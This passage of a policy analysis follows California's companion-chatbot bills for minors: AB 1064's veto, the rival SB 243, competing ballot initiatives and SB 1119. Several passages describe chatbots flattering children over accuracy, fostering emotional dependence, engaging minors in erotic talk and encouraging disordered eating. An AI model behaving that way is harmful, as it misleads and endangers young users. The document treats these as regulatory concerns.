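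The coalition also said the standards were too subjective to follow. In April it warned that, because the bill did not define harm, one parent might sue over a chatbot's discussion of Ayn Rand and another over Karl Marx. The final list of six behaviours largely removes that concern, because it does not include explaining an author's ideas. By September the coalition had new examples, including a child who asks whether Santa is real and a user with an undisclosed eating disorder who asks for weight-loss tips. Tosney describes the list as "closed" and limited to the most harmful behaviours, but he does not address either example.

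The coalition argued that unclear rules and the threat of lawsuits would lead companies to shut minors out, and that students would lose tutors and translation tools. The staff's assurance that the bill banned no product does not answer this objection, because the assurance depended on the health and safety exception that lawmakers removed in May. This was the strongest objection to the final text. An operator can make a bad reply less likely but can hardly prove that its chatbot is incapable of one, so the safest course would have been to exclude minors or remove the companion features.

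CCIA's estimate of the cost to the state is much weaker. The group warned that California could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue, assuming the state would miss most of AI's contribution to economic growth. It used the same figures in its August and September letters, even though lawmakers had removed much of the bill in between. The September letter also criticised a phrase that was no longer in the bill, about products "intended to be used" by children.

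The coalition argued throughout that the bill violated the First Amendment. It relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It said that minors have a right to receive information and that 16- and 17-year-olds have an especially strong claim to it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in April, when the bill targeted therapy, harmful attachment and manipulation. They left open whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, and argued that the restrictions were content-neutral, meaning they did not depend on the message, and that children have weaker speech rights than adults.

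That defence would have been harder to make for the final list, because whether a chatbot encourages drinking or puts agreement ahead of accuracy depends on what it tells the child. The ban on sexual material had firmer support, because the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep pornography from minors. In footnotes to its July analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee also warned that courts had blocked two other California laws on children's online safety. One was SB 976, from which AB 1064 later took its age rule.

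### The Santa example under the final text

AB 1064 would have applied only to chatbots that met all three parts of its definition of a companion chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot that never asked unprompted emotional questions would not have met the definition, so the bill would not have applied if it told a seven-year-old that Santa is real.

If a chatbot met the definition, the operator's obligations would have depended on the user's age. Before 2027, they would have applied only if the operator knew the user was a child. The bill did not say whether a child who mentions being seven in a conversation has given the company "actual knowledge", so a court would have had to decide.

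Saying yes confirms the child's belief at the expense of accuracy, which comes close to the fifth behaviour. The bill's wording is "factual accuracy or the child's safety", so an untruth could be enough even if it put nobody in danger. A court could have read "prioritizing" to cover a single kind fib, or only a chatbot that habitually tells users what they want to hear. Tosney's summary describes this behaviour as "excessive sycophancy", which favours the second reading, but the word "excessive" is not in the bill. The chatbot could have avoided the problem by suggesting that the child ask a parent.

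The practical risk to the company was small. A family would have had to prove actual harm, which is hard to imagine here. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 without showing harm, but a case about Santa would probably not have been a priority.

The weight-loss example is more serious because a teenager with an eating disorder might act on ordinary diet advice and become ill. The bill made no exception for an operator that did not know about the disorder, but the family would still have had to persuade a court that the chatbot was foreseeably capable of "encouraging" disordered eating. Praise for skipping meals probably would have met that test, and general tips on healthy meals probably would not have. Many real conversations would fall between the two, and the bill gave companies no guidance on where the line was.

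## The coalition, the rival bill and the veto

By 22 September 2025, nearly 70 organisations wanted Newsom to sign AB 1064, and more than two-thirds of the members of each house had voted for it. Three weeks later he vetoed it and signed SB 243, a weaker bill on the same products. Some of AB 1064's opponents had come to prefer SB 243.

### The coalition

Most of the organisations joined late. On 8 September, days before the Senate voted, Common Sense Media counted more than two dozen supporters. They included the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, Tech Oversight California, the AI policy group Encode AI, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Tech Justice Law Project, which sued OpenAI that November.

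Two weeks later, the total had more than doubled, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). That announcement also named the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), the Kids Code Coalition, the California Catholic Conference and Attorney General Bonta, whose office would have enforced the bill.

The partners wrote a joint letter to senators before the vote and another to Newsom after it. In August, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California hosted a panel on children's online safety, where Bauer-Kahan appeared with Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the governor's wife. Siebel Newsom called regulation "essential" and warned that "we're going to lose more kids" without it, Lima-Strong reported. Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Adam Raine's parents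 also urged Newsom to sign the bill.

The number of organisations that lent their names does not measure how much work each did. Tech Oversight California, one of the most visible partners, had reported only $1,500 in lobbying for the first half of the year. The surge followed both the news of the Raine lawsuit in late August and the amendments of 5 September, which confined the bill to companion chatbots. Either could have brought in groups that had stayed out, so the cause is hard to determine.

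### SB 243, the rival bill

Senator Padilla's SB 243 protects users of all ages and adds some rules for minors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) sets out the law as Newsom signed it. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
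- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027

An operator that follows the protocol and sends the reminders can still offer companion chatbots to children.

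Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California and the California pediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote, after amendments removed independent audits, delayed some requirements and exempted video games and smart speakers. The Tech Oversight Project told lawmakers that the amendments "set the lowest possible bar" for companies. The pediatricians feared that the bill would "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Mothers Against Media Addiction, another advocacy group, also dropped its support and blamed "dirty tricks" by the industry.

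The industry group TechNet later wrote to the Assembly committee that lawmakers had removed the audits after companies explained the compliance burden and the risk of disclosing proprietary information.

As advocates left, two industry groups that had opposed both bills, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to favour SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064. The Chamber's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns about it, and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills.

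Padilla defended the compromise as necessary, telling Lima-Strong that he would like the strongest possible protections but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. He and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills, and neither thought Newsom had to choose between them. Steyer saw less value in what was left of SB 243, calling it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

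SB 243 lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas AB 1064 set no minimum damages for families who sued. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* reported a common complaint from advocates that SB 243 protects minors only if the platform has "actual knowledge" of their age, which companies can easily deny having. AB 1064 would have used the same standard until the end of 2026. The bills differed mainly in what an operator had to do once it knew a user was a minor.

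### The votes

AB 1064 passed every floor vote comfortably. The Assembly voted twice, first on its own version and then on whether to accept the Senate's amendments. *Governor's Veto* lists each member's vote.

| Vote | Yes | No | Not voting | Needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, first passage | 59 | 12 | 8 | 54 |
| Senate | 31 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Assembly, on the Senate's amendments | 60 | 8 | 12 | 54 |

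Narrowing the bill seems to have won over some opponents. Three Republicans who had voted against the first version, Leticia Castillo, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted for the final one. Three more moved from "no" to not voting.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The bill had passed with six votes more than that in the Assembly and four more in the Senate, but the veto stood. Overrides are rare in California, and voting for a bill does not commit a legislator to overriding the governor, especially when most of those who voted for it belong to his party.

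### The veto message and the reactions

Newsom's one objection in his veto message was that AB 1064 imposed such broad restrictions that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that they cannot learn this if the law keeps them from using it.

Newsom called the interactions AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work with the legislature on a new bill in 2026, building on SB 243. He also overstated SB 243's protections, writing that it required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. The law requires only reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and direct suggestions that a minor engage in sexual conduct. Written erotic role-play could fall outside it, whereas AB 1064 listed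 erotic interactions among its six prohibited behaviours.

Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Steyer said the governor had "clearly" been under tremendous pressure from the technology lobby. TechNet thanked Newsom and said the bill had threatened students' access to AI learning tools and "potentially life-saving medical treatments".

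Within days, though, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, told Axios that the group needed to better understand the governor's concerns, because the bill had "placed very strict limits". Bauer-Kahan also said she was open to talks with the administration.

### Lobbying pressure or the bill's breadth

Newsom's objection was also the industry's main one. CCIA's coalition had told him that AB 1064 "effectively BANS access" to general-purpose AI for anyone under 18, and he wrote that he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The resemblance suggests that the argument reached him and he accepted it. It is weaker evidence of pressure, because the argument had merit. Excluding minors would have been the safest way to comply. He also did not repeat the industry's other complaints, about the First Amendment, private lawsuits and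 harm to California's companies.

Newsom's office had already been involved in the rival bill, SB 243. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong anonymously that the bill's late amendments were made in consultation with the office, and Padilla said openly that he had been working "very collaboratively" with it. The governor therefore had a stake in SB 243 before either bill reached his desk. It is not known who asked for which amendment, or whether the office was passing on the industry's requests or making its own.

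Newsom's other decisions that autumn suggest he was not simply doing what technology companies wanted. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) lists 16 bills he had signed. One was AB 56, Bauer-Kahan's bill for warning labels on social media, which Common Sense Media had also sponsored. Another, AB 1043, requires operating systems and app stores to signal a user's age range to apps. He signed SB 243 itself over the objections of the American Innovators Network.

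The list also includes SB 53, on large AI developers, but that bill is weaker evidence of independence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it grew out of a report by scholars whom the state had asked for guidance. Newsom therefore had more reason to sign it than a bill from an advocacy group. It does fit a pattern, since he signed it in 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a more sweeping AI safety bill.

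The prediction of a ban gained some support on 29 October, about two weeks after the veto, when Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from its chatbots. The company was facing several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and AB 1064 would have made such suits easier to bring. OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, had instead introduced parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress. Legal risk can lead a company to exclude minors, but it does not have to, and many of the bill's supporters would have welcomed Character.AI's decision.

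The bill's breadth is enough to explain the veto without any improper influence. The lobbying may still have mattered, because the companies and their associations spent months pressing this same objection on legislators, the public and the governor. The correspondence and meeting records of Newsom's office would be better evidence of how much difference they made than his public statements.

### The ballot measures

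In October 2025, Common Sense Media's Steyer submitted a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, without waiting for the governor's new bill. It would have made the state create a risk framework for AI products and identify those that were "unacceptable" for children, according to a Sacramento Bee story carried by ArcaMax. This revived the approach lawmakers had cut from AB 1064 in May. The initiative would also have banned smartphones for pupils at school and kept minors from chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

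OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In December, the company filed a competing initiative. CalMatters (2026) reported that it largely repeated what SB 243 already required. Under the terms of both initiatives, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both. Critics called the filing manipulative.

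On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had worked together on teacher training since 2024, announced a single ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or fostering emotional dependence. It left out the earlier proposals to ban smartphones and to prohibit chatbots capable of erotic talk. Steyer said the deal would avoid confusing voters with competing measures (Common Sense Media, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign committee and was still its only funder in April.

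The deal split the coalition. CITED and Tech Oversight California, both supporters of AB 1064, wrote to lawmakers that the measure would shield AI companies from liability by protecting children only against "severe harms", a term whose definition left out emotional distress. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of CITED objected that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had worked together on earlier bills. He also warned that changing the law later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Padilla, too, wanted lawmakers to handle the matter. Bauer-Kahan said she was pleased to see Common Sense Media and OpenAI join forces, but added that the legislature's role was unchanged.

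On 12 February Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the initiative. In March a coalition that included the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) sought a firmer commitment, asking the company to withdraw the measure fully. By July, according to the Assembly privacy committee's staff, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had halted the effort.

### SB 1119

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks took up the subject in the legislature instead. Their bill, SB 1119, built on the framework of the abandoned initiative, and they named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Common Sense Media endorsed the bill on 26 March in *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), this time as a supporter rather than the sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) names Padilla himself as sponsor.

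In July, trade groups including CCIA and TechNet still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. OpenAI, which had argued against any state regulation of AI a year earlier, chose to negotiate. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, one of the company's policy executives, worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks sometimes grew heated. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

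Lawmakers amended the bill on Friday 28 August, partly to limit when families could sue, and passed it the following Monday. OpenAI published a statement of support shortly before the vote. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) relayed a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to reach the governor the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman had anything to do with the amendments. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

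The table compares the final text of AB 1064 with SB 1119. Entries marked "June" come from the Assembly committee's account of the 25 June version, and lawmakers may have changed those details before passage.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Offer a child no companion chatbot that could foreseeably behave in any of six harmful ways | Take reasonable measures to prevent listed harmful outputs |
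| Flattery | No putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety | No "excessively sycophantic" replies that impair a child's autonomy (June) |
| Parents | No required controls | Parental controls; alerts within 12 hours of a serious risk if accounts are linked (June) |
| Time limits | None | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them (June) |
| Advertising and data | No rules | Limits on targeted advertising; ban on selling children's chat data |
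| Outside scrutiny | None | Independent audits and a system for reporting incidents |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one (June) |
| Lawsuits by families | Allowed for actual harm | Allowed for actual harm (June), then narrowed in August |

SB 1119 requires far more of operators than AB 1064 would have, but it is easier to comply with. A company that has taken reasonable measures can defend itself even if its chatbot sometimes produces a harmful reply. Under AB 1064, it could have broken the law simply because such a reply was foreseeable. The June wording on flattery also resolves the Santa example, since a kind fib would hardly impair a seven-year-old's autonomy.

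SB 1119's change to the main duty addresses the objection in Newsom's veto message, which supports the view that AB 1064's breadth was his real concern. But his signing of SB 1119 does not prove this, because the industry's position had also changed. OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against AB 1064, but it publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1119.
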